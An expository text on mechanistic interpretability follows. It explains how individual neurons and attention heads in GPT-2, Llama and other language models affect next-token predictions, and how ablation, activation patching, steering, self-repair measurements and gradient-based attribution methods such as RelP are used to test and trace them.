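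They give five more examples of neurons in the second half of the model that turn attention heads up or down. Three of these neurons are in layer 14 and act on the same head in layer 15. The experiments measured attention and the size of the head's output, but not the next-word probabilities, so they show that the neurons affect the heads but not how much this indirectly changes the logits.

Later work supports the idea of a resting position in other models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that seems to be active only when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token, whose value vector is small, so the head changes the stream very little.

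But more attention to the first token can also make a head's output larger. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the output is smallest when the first token has an intermediate share of the attention, because the first token's value vector points in roughly the opposite direction to the others. If the other tokens' average value vector has length 1 and the first token's has length 0.2 in the opposite direction, they cancel when the first token has about 83% of the attention. At 100%, the output has length 0.2, so a neuron that pushed attention past 83% would make the output larger again.

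### Heads that activate token-predicting neurons

Attention heads can also affect later neurons. A head can promote a word directly by writing a vector that aligns with the word's row of the unembedding, as induction heads do when they copy a word from earlier in the text. It can also activate a later neuron that promotes the word, even if the word has not appeared in the text.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for this second route in GPT-2 and Pythia. In GPT-2 Large, they chose the 40 neurons in each of the last five layers whose output weights had the largest dot product with a single token's vector. They then ran 10,000 passages through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. For each passage, they measured a head's contribution to the neuron by

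head attribution score = head output · neuron's input weights

A head's score is calculated like A's contribution to B, but with the head in place of A and without the normalisation scale. A head counted as active for the neuron if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average across heads.

Some heads activated a neuron only in particular contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" had two such heads, one active in rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and the other before identification numbers, as in "passport number". Several heads can therefore activate the same neuron, each for a different use of its word.

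To see how common such patterns were, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then predict its activity on ten new passages. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some heads scored much higher, but GPT-4 evidently could not find a simple description for most of them. It did particularly badly with heads that responded to repeated phrases, because each passage repeated a different phrase. The passages also activated the neurons unusually strongly, so the heads may matter less at ordinary activations.

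Neo and colleagues also set the output of single heads to zero in three sizes of GPT-2. The probability of the neuron's token fell more in passages where the head had been active for that neuron. The difference was statistically clear but small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may respond to the same contexts, or that later components may compensate for the missing head.

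However, removing a whole head doesn't isolate its effect through the neuron, because it also removes the head's direct effect on the logits and its effects on other components. A more specific test would be path ablation, which means removing the head's output only from the neuron's input and measuring how far the word's probability falls. This would still miss heads that activate a neuron through other components, as the induction heads that influence entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small seem to do.

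## How can one test what a single neuron does to a prediction?

To find out whether a prediction depends on a neuron, researchers change the neuron's activation, rerun the rest of the model, and compare the new prediction with the old one. They can remove the activation, replace it with one from another text, or increase it. Researchers use these methods to answer different questions, and later layers often change in ways that hide part of the neuron's effect. One well-known example is an investigation of a GPT-2 neuron that promotes " an".

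### Finding the " an" neuron

A language model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the word that determines which is correct. In 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo tried to find out how GPT-2 does this. They found it surprisingly hard to find a prompt that made GPT-2 Small predict " an", so they moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", after which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, the model ranked continuations such as " up" higher.

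Miller and Neo applied the logit lens between layers and plotted the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". Over the first 30 layers, the difference moved towards " a", the more common word. After the MLP in layer 31, the difference jumped towards " an" by about 1.5.

The logit lens shows where the running total changes, but not whether that change makes the model treat apples differently from other fruit. To test this, they used activation patching. They replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made the model prefer " a". Then they ran the lemon prompt again and again, each time overwriting one layer's output with its output from the apple prompt, and calculated

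recovery = (patched difference − lemon difference) / (apple difference − lemon difference)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the apple result. MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so the analysis focused on layer 31.

Neurons in the same layer don't affect each other, so Miller and Neo could patch the 5,120 neurons of layer 31 one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference. Patching the whole layer recovered 49%, so the other neurons' changes added nothing overall, though some may have pushed towards " an" and others towards " a".

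The neuron's output weights are consistent with this result. Their dot product with " an" is higher than with any other token, and no other neuron in the model has nearly as high a dot product with " an". The few other tokens with high dot products include "An", " An" and "an".

These tests used only one pair of prompts, so Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and above an activation of about 10 it almost always was. The results also showed why prompts had been so hard to find. The token " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the text but was the top prediction only 1,500 times.

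This check shows that the neuron is active in the right places, but not that it causes the predictions there. Other neurons with fairly high dot products with " an" could be active in the same places. The neurons that suppress years are also most active just before years, so a correlation can't show whether a neuron raises or lowers a word's probability. For the " an" neuron, the patching result and the weights supply the missing causal evidence, at least for one pair of prompts. How the model predicts that a vowel is coming remains unexplained. The patching results suggest that information about "apple" reaches the word "picked" through the attention layer in layer 26, well before neuron 892 uses it.

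### A neuron for " though" and " however"

Miller and Neo then looked for other tokens that had a much higher dot product with one neuron than with any other. One was " though", whose dot product was highest with neuron 1921 in layer 28. But over the same 10 million tokens, this neuron's activation tracked predictions of " though" much less closely than neuron 892's activation tracked predictions of " an".

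The texts that activated the neuron most strongly showed why. The neuron also promotes " however", and the analysis counted it as a failure whenever the model predicted " however" instead. Miller and Neo had checked that no other neuron strongly promoted the token, but they hadn't checked whether this neuron strongly promoted other tokens too. When they required both conditions, the five best token-neuron pairs all showed strong correlations. The top pair was the token "i" and neuron 4142 in layer 33.

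A patching experiment that measured the logit of " though" minus that of " however" would hardly register this neuron.

### Why half the recovery isn't half the layer's contribution

Layer 31 seemed to add about 1.5 to the logit difference and the neuron only about 0.4, so a commenter on the investigation asked what accounted for the other 1.1. Miller and Neo replied that their charts used different units. The 1.5 was in logits, but the patching charts showed the share of the difference recovered. The 0.4 therefore appears to be a rough reading of a share, and subtracting it from 1.5 is meaningless.

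Even if the neuron's direct contribution were 0.4 logits, patching it could still recover half the difference between the prompts. Suppose " an" leads " a" by 0.6 logits on the apple prompt and trails it by 0.4 on the lemon prompt, a gap of 1. On the apple prompt, layer 31 adds 1.5 in favor of " an", with 0.4 from neuron 892 and 1.1 from the other neurons. On the lemon prompt, the other neurons still add 1.1, but neuron 892 adds nothing. Patching neuron 892 into the lemon prompt then adds 0.4 directly. If this change causes later layers to add another 0.1, patching recovers 0.5, or half the gap. Patching the whole layer gives the same result, because the other neurons don't change.

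In this example, the direct contribution measures what the neuron adds on the apple prompt. The recovery measures how much of the difference between the prompts depends on the neuron, including its effects through later layers.

Neither number explains why patching the whole layer recovers only half, and Miller and Neo were not sure of the reason. They suggested that a later MLP layer, perhaps layer 33, promotes " a" on the lemon prompt, and that patching layer 31 does little to prevent this.

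### Patching in both directions

Miller and Neo copied activations from the prompt that produced " an" into the one that didn't. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising goes the other way: it would copy the neuron's lemon activation into the apple run, to test whether the apple activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree when a prediction depends on two neurons:

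| How the two neurons combine | Denoising one neuron | Noising one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Restores the prediction | Has no effect |
| Both are needed | Has no effect | Breaks the prediction |

Recovering half the difference therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 Large would lose half of it without neuron 892.

Denoising also counts the computation of earlier layers as part of a neuron's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination promotes "Prize". Patching only the neuron's activation restores the prediction, although the neuron would not have become active without the head. Likewise, the apple activation of neuron 892 already reflects what earlier layers computed from "apple".

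The choice of prompts limits which neurons patching can find. The apple and lemon prompts both call for an article, so patching between them misses any neuron that only raises the probability of articles in general. Finding those neurons would require a second prompt that calls for some other kind of word.

### What to put in place of an activation

Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, since every later layer still receives a sum that includes the neuron's output. The table compares the usual replacement values with patching and with steering, which sets an activation to a chosen value or multiplies it.

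| Method | New activation | What it asks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What if the neuron wrote nothing? | Zero may be an unusual value for this neuron |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many texts | What does its departure from the average add? | It may rarely take the average value, and any constant contribution stays in place |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another text | What if it had reacted to different text? | The new value can carry false information |
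| Patching | Its value on a matched text | How much of the difference between the texts depends on it? | It misses whatever the texts have in common |
| Steering | A chosen value or multiple | What can the neuron do when pushed? | The value may be far outside the normal range |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement for a neuron's activation. Zero means "inactive" for a ReLU neuron, but if a gated neuron's activation is usually around −2, setting it to zero is a large increase.

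Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take two matched texts, such as a true and a false version of the same statement. Let a be the neuron's activation on the text under study, a′ its activation on the other text, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes any sign of which text the model is reading, and −1 gives the neuron the other text's activation. If the activations are 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, zero ablation has a dose of −2. It removes the neuron's evidence that the statement is true and also pushes the neuron beyond its value for the false statement. If the activations are 3 and −3, zero ablation has a dose of 0, and the neuron favours neither version. Setting a thousand activations to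 zero may therefore apply a different dose to each one.

An ablation can harm a model's predictions in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, or a combination of activations that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the neuron's activation with the constant that harms the predictions least. Any extra damage from another replacement that doesn't depend on the input must then be due to spoofing.

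The test used GPT-2 Small and prompts like the one about John, Mary and the milk. For the median component, substituting the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the figures for single neurons could be quite different.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared ablation methods on smaller units in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, though again not on MLP neurons. Their "attention neurons" are the entries of the vector that a head computes before its output matrix. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. When they replaced the values of a random half of its attention neurons, accuracy fell to 48% with zeros, 50% with means and 51% with each neuron's most common value. With values from random or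 generated text, it fell to between 18% and 27%. Most attention neurons have activations centred on zero, which probably explains why zeros worked so well here and so badly in Li and Janson's test.

### Turning a neuron up

Steering can have strong effects because the experimenter can make the change as large as necessary. For example, Geva and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by setting the activations of ten neurons to 3. But a strong effect at a high activation is weak evidence of how a neuron affects predictions on ordinary text.

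The formula for the logits shows what happens in the extreme. If a neuron in the last layer of a model with RMSNorm writes ao, and r is the rest of the final stream, the logit of token t is

zₜ = vₜ · (r + ao) / RMS(r + ao)

As the activation a increases, r matters less, and the logit approaches vₜ · o / RMS(o), which is the same for every text. With a large enough activation, a neuron that favours " an" makes " an" the top prediction even where no article could follow.

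*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that some published experiments multiply activations by as much as 15. It shows that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often move a model's activations outside their natural distribution. Patching can produce an unnatural combination of activations even when each one is normal. For example, without patching, one neuron may never take its apple activation while the model processes the lemon prompt.

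An unnatural state can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that some patches work through a normally dormant pathway, although researchers dispute how common this is. The debate concerns patching arbitrary directions in the stream, but setting a neuron to an extreme value could cause the same problem by activating later neurons that it normally leaves inactive.

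One useful check is to make an equally large change somewhere it should not matter. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports steering, patching and adding noise to Gemma 3's stream at two adjacent token positions. The changes moved the stream about equally far from its usual values at both positions but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

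The next layer may also undo part of a change. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, these outputs pointed in somewhat opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs extreme amplification. They measured whole layers, not single neurons, and found no such pattern in GPT-2.

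### Why removing a component often changes so little

One might expect removing a component to lower a token's logit by at least the component's direct effect, since later layers that rely on it could also suffer. The opposite is often true. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the discrepancy as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

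If a component directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The first systematic measurements were of whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, then replaced one layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured all the direct effects again.

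In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers that normally lowered the logit of the top token also lowered it less after the ablation. For layers in the middle of the model, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in the compensation.

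Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such backups because of dropout. The Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads rather than layers, and ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for some models. Self-repair appeared in every model family they tried, but it was incomplete and erratic. A model could barely compensate for the loss of a head on one token and overcompensate for the loss of the same head on the next, so that removing it improved the prediction.

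Part of this repair requires no reaction from any other component. Removing a head usually shrinks the final stream, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S is the normalisation scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, and no later component reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

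Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 (measured from the average over all tokens), a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit of 15.

Rushing and Nanda found that this effect offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide. How often the scale shrank also depended on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

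MLP neurons account for another part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last layer that lower the logit a head raises, and lower it less when the head is removed. They call this anti-erasure. When they removed a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. These neurons varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

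### Do later neurons notice that something is missing?

A single ablation shows a neuron's behaviour at only one point besides the original run, so it can't show whether later components compensate for a loss, as the word "repair" suggests. A neuron that always opposes the removed component would produce the same measurement, because its opposition would shrink along with its input.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose to separate them, this time changing one or two neurons. They asked four models (a Llama, a Gemma, a Qwen and a Mistral) whether statements were true or false. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two neurons with those from the opposite version of the statement removed 53% to 57% of the gap between the right and wrong answers. The researchers then changed these neurons by different amounts and measured the contribution of later components, many of them single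 neurons.

If a later component switched on to replace what was lost, its contribution should stay level at first and then jump. Instead, contributions followed roughly straight lines:

contribution = own part + γλ

Here λ is the dose and γ is a fixed number for each later component. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they worked against the core neurons even in the unmodified model. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well.

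Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair comes from an opposing effect that is already present before ablation, and that ablation only removes what was offsetting it. This contradicts Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. The evidence for such opposing effects is strong on this task, but it covers only true-or-false answers and components selected because their logit effects involve words related to truth. Most smooth responses also look fairly straight over a short range.

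The normalisation scale explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This could be because removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's activation with its value from a matched statement need not.

### When several neurons do the same job

Ablation can also miss a neuron's effect because other neurons do the same thing. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an", one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14.

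They tested the neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the neurons mattered for them. The table shows how much each change shifted the next-word probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Change | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Set the six neurons to zero | 4.99 |
| Set every neuron in the six layers to zero, except four that rank among the most important on more than 20% of texts | 3.15 |
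| Same, but also keep the six neurons | 0.053 |

The six neurons being studied were necessary on most of the prompts, whereas setting six random neurons to zero usually changed almost nothing. They could also nearly replace the 86,016 neurons in their layers. Removing any one of the studied neurons did almost no damage, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

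Oddly, removing the six neurons did more harm than removing nearly everything in their layers. Perhaps some of the remaining neurons make other words more likely when the six no longer counteract them.

In a more extreme case, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling certain critical neurons one by one had little effect on a model's performance, but disabling the whole set made it collapse.

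*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding such substitutes by first removing the known components, then looking for others whose removal has become more harmful. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, this method found backup attention heads that researchers already knew about. The paper also shows that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

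A related test measures whether two components' effects simply add up. Let Y be a logit difference. Then

interaction = Y(both changed) − Y(only first changed) − Y(only second changed) + Y(neither changed)

In the earlier example, neither neuron A nor neuron D could activate neuron B alone, but together they added 0.36 to a logit. Changing only one of them would give an effect of 0 and miss the interaction of 0.36.

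Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, used this test on pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They fixed the later head's output so that the earlier head couldn't change it. The interaction was typically 2.6% of the later head's usual effect, though the largest value in a typical run was 17%. The combined effect of two heads was therefore usually close to the sum of their separate effects. That may not hold for neurons that act through a later neuron's threshold.

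### What a convincing test must include

A test should start with a specific claim, such as "neuron 892 raises ' an' relative to ' a' when the next word is likely to begin with a vowel". Kadu and colleagues recommend recording whether one chose the hypothesis and the criteria for success before or after seeing the data. The prompts should include many where the claim predicts an effect and many where it predicts none, and they should be chosen without regard to the neuron's activation. For neuron 892, the apple and lemon prompts would be one pair among hundreds, with other pairs using different nouns, sentence structures and topics.

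The experimenter should patch each pair in both directions, because Miller and Neo's result shows only that the neuron's activation can partly restore " an". Replacing the activation with several values from its normal range would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at extremes. Making the same changes to random neurons in the layer, ideally ones that write vectors of similar length, provides a baseline.

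The results should give the direct and total effects separately, with the total effect measured once with the final normalisation scale frozen and once with it free to change. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the scale to avoid artefacts, but for an entropy neuron that would remove most of the effect under study. The individual logits of " an" and " a" are also worth reporting, along with a measure of the whole distribution such as KL divergence.

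Finally, the experimenter should remove the neuron both alone and together with likely substitutes, such as other neurons whose output weights point towards " an". If removing neuron 892 alone changes little but removing the group makes " an" much less likely, the neuron contributes to the prediction but is not essential to it. If removing the whole group makes no difference, the high dot products with " an" were a poor guide to what these neurons do in the model.

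## How are neurons' effects traced through a whole model on one prompt?

Ablation and patching work well for testing a neuron that researchers already suspect is important. To find which neurons matter for a given prediction, and how they affect each other, researchers need to score all of them at once. They do this with gradients, then check the highest-scoring neurons with ablation or steering.

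### Why gradients instead of experiments

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, which makes 458,752 activations at each token position and about 9 million for a prompt of 20 tokens. Patching each activation takes a separate run of the model, so a single prompt would take about two and a half hours at 1,000 runs per second. Testing every direct connection between two neurons separately would take about 20 trillion runs.

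The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, works backwards from the output and finds the gradient for every activation in one pass. If a neuron's activation is a on the prompt under study and a′ on a comparison prompt, we can then estimate how much the difference matters:

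score = (a − a′) × gradient

This method, attribution patching, takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many neurons the model has.

The estimate can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes only small changes. In the earlier example, neuron A, with an activation of 2, acts on a word's logit through neuron B. In the text where B's input is −0.5 without A and 0.3 with it, A adds 0.18 to the logit through B. The gradient at the actual activations is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the estimate is 2 × 0.24 = 0.48. It is too high because B switches off once A's activation falls below 1.25, and the gradient at 2 doesn't reflect that.

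Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, corrects for this by averaging the gradient over the whole range from a′ to a:

score = (a − a′) × average gradient between a′ and a

As A's activation rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 0 up to 1.25 and 0.24 after that. The average is 0.09, which gives the correct effect of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. Averaging the gradient is always accurate for one neuron at a time if the steps are small enough, but it takes even longer than patching. To save time, researchers have to move many activations together and take only a few steps. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each with its own backward pass, and still describe the method as imprecise.

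### RelP freezes parts of the model

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass but changes how that pass treats the nonlinear parts of the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently at about the same time, and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons. The model runs forwards as usual, so its predictions stay the same. The backward pass then follows four rules:

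- **Normalisation.** Treat the normalisation scale as a constant.
- **Attention.** Treat each head's attention weights as constants, so that the head only passes on values in fixed proportions.
- **Activation function.** Swish multiplies its input z by a sigmoid factor, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Treat this factor as a constant.
- **Products.** Where the model multiplies two readings of the stream, as in a gated MLP, halve the gradient through each.

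Freezing the sigmoid factor replaces the slope of Swish at one point with its average slope between zero and that point. The two slopes can differ a lot. At an input of about −1.28, Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give the gate no credit even though its output is not zero. The frozen factor is 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the correct output of −0.28.

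The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's gate reading is 2 and its other reading is 1.5. The sigmoid factor is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.64. The gradient with respect to the gate reading is 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.32, and multiplying it by the reading gives a score of 2.64. The same calculation gives the other reading 2.64 as well. The two scores would then add up to 5.28, twice the activation. With the gradients halved, each reading gets 1.32.

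Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects measured by patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John, Mary and the milk. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the estimates from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, while those from RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better in the seven other models they tried, including Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-2B.

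The advantage isn't always so large. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on a public benchmark of five tasks that scores connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. They measured how far the selected circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. RelP and attribution patching with ordinary gradients both scored 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

### Why the scores are conserved

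With these rules, no credit appears or disappears on the way back through the model. The reason is a property of linear functions. If f is linear and has no constant term, then

x₁ × (gradient for x₁) + x₂ × (gradient for x₂) + … = f(x)

so multiplying each input by its gradient divides the output exactly among the inputs. Normalisation with a fixed scale is linear, and so is attention with fixed weights. A gated MLP with fixed sigmoid factors isn't linear, because doubling its input quadruples its output. For a function of this kind, the sum on the left comes to 2f(x), and halving the gradients brings it back to f(x).

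Each layer adds F(r) to the residual stream r, so the stream's score after the layer has one part for r and one for F(r). The part for r passes straight back along the residual stream, and the part for F(r) is divided among the entries of r, which keeps the total the same before and after the layer. If the logit is 15, the scores of the residual stream's entries, over all token positions, sum to 15 at every depth. This holds exactly for models without bias terms, such as Llama. In other models, part of the score goes to the biases.

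The scores of neurons in different layers don't add up in this way, because they overlap. If neuron A raises a logit by activating neuron B in a later layer, both neurons' scores include that increase.

Freezing also hides some of the effects described in earlier sections. An entropy neuron works by changing the normalisation scale, which RelP freezes, so the neuron's score leaves out almost all of its main effect. RelP also freezes attention weights, so the score would not include how an attention deactivation neuron weakens a head. A neuron with a low score may therefore still matter to the prediction.

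### Scoring the connections between neurons

To trace a circuit, we also need to know which neurons activate which. An edge score uses the same calculation, with a later neuron's activation in place of the logit:

edge score from A to B = A's activation × gradient of B's activation with respect to A's

This estimates how much of B's activation comes from A. Arora and colleagues then convert it into an amount of the final output:

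flow from A to B = (edge score / B's activation) × B's score

In the earlier example with three neurons, B's activation is 1.3, of which A supplies 0.8. Each unit of B adds 0.6 to the logit directly and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 through neuron C, so B's score is 1.3 × 0.675 = 0.88. The flow from A to B is (0.8 / 1.3) × 0.88 = 0.54. This equals the combined contribution of the two paths that start with A → B in the earlier table, 0.48 and 0.06.

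The gradient from A to C includes two routes, one direct and one through B. With both, the edge score is 2 × (−0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = −0.8, which is A's total effect on C. If we block the backward pass through the MLP layers between A and C, only the direct route remains, and the score is 2 × (−0.5) = −1, A's direct effect. A graph of direct effects is easier to interpret because the route through B appears only once, as an edge from A to B followed by one from B to C.

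A "direct" edge in this sense can still pass through attention heads, and an edge between neurons at different token positions always does. The edge score includes what a head carries from one neuron to the other, but not any change in where the head attends. In terms of virtual weights, the score is the sum of the connection along the residual stream and the connections through all the heads in between, with each head's attention weights fixed at their values on this prompt.

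### How many neurons does verb agreement need?

To check whether the scores identify the right neurons, Arora and colleagues used a standard subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts follow four templates, from "The parents" (next word "are") to harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers" (next word "like"). Each prompt has a partner in which the noun switches between singular and plural. The researchers scored the neurons on 300 pairs per template, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

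The measure, m, is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They calculated it with only the circuit's neurons active and the others at their averages, then with the circuit's neurons at their averages and the others active, and finally with all neurons at their averages. This gives two scores:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of full model − m with no neurons)

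completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of full model − m with no neurons)

Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If m is 1.2 with the circuit removed, its completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task.

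With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both. A neuron counts separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons may be lower. The attention heads kept working normally, so these neurons don't do the task alone.

The choice of unit mattered even more than the choice of method. Neuron activations had about a hundredfold advantage over coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs in Llama, and Arora and colleagues also found an advantage in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread throughout the model.

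In prompts from one template, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons seem to have different roles at different words. At "secretaries" and "near", they were mostly in the middle layers and related to the number of the noun. One of them, in layer 17, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, most were in the last few layers and related to the form of the verb.

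The connections, or edges, were harder to reduce. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers removed the weakest edges, along with any neuron that lost all its incoming or outgoing edges. Keeping about a tenth of the candidate edges gave a faithfulness of over 80%. This result required blocking gradients through the MLP layers in between. Edge scores based on total effects did worse, as did integrated gradients.

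### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers this question. They scored each neuron by its effect on the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of this sum. Unlike a logit difference, the sum also captures neurons that raise all five logits by similar amounts.

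They left out 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every task and at many token positions, leaving 257. From these they picked 23 with informative descriptions, which a language model had written earlier from the texts that activate each neuron most. They sorted the 23 into six groups and multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4.

| Group | Neurons | A neuron in the group | Did steering change the top answer? |
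|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | active on Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | active on statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | active on places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | neuron 3093 in layer 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | active on "is" when the text is about state capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | active on words ending in "un" | Yes |

The changes matched the groups' labels. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model answered with a different state's capital. This suggests that the model represents "Texas" as a separate step and doesn't simply associate Dallas with Austin.

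Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Perhaps some of the 234 neurons left out of the groups also represent that the question is about a state, or perhaps the six neurons in this group matter less here than their descriptions suggest. The successes also warrant some caution, because the researchers chose a different multiplier for each group, and a multiplier of −4 takes a neuron far outside its normal range.

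A test of a single neuron is more convincing. The researchers took L23/N8079 (neuron 8079 in layer 23), which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and multiplied its activation by numbers from 0 to 2 in 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had evidently computed the state in these cases, and the neuron helped determine whether it went on to output the capital.

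### Describing a circuit automatically

It's hard to read 257 neurons by hand, and their descriptions can be misleading. Arora and colleagues also traced 10,000 addition problems and found a neuron in layer 21 that contributes almost only when the sum ends in 1. Its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron contributes when the sum ends in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents.

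*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this part of the work. For each neuron in a circuit, it computes how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each of the top logits. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. ADAG combines the two similarities using their harmonic mean, so neurons that react to the same word but affect the top logits differently rarely end up together. For example, if two neurons have a similarity of 0.9 in their inputs but only 0.1 in their outputs, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

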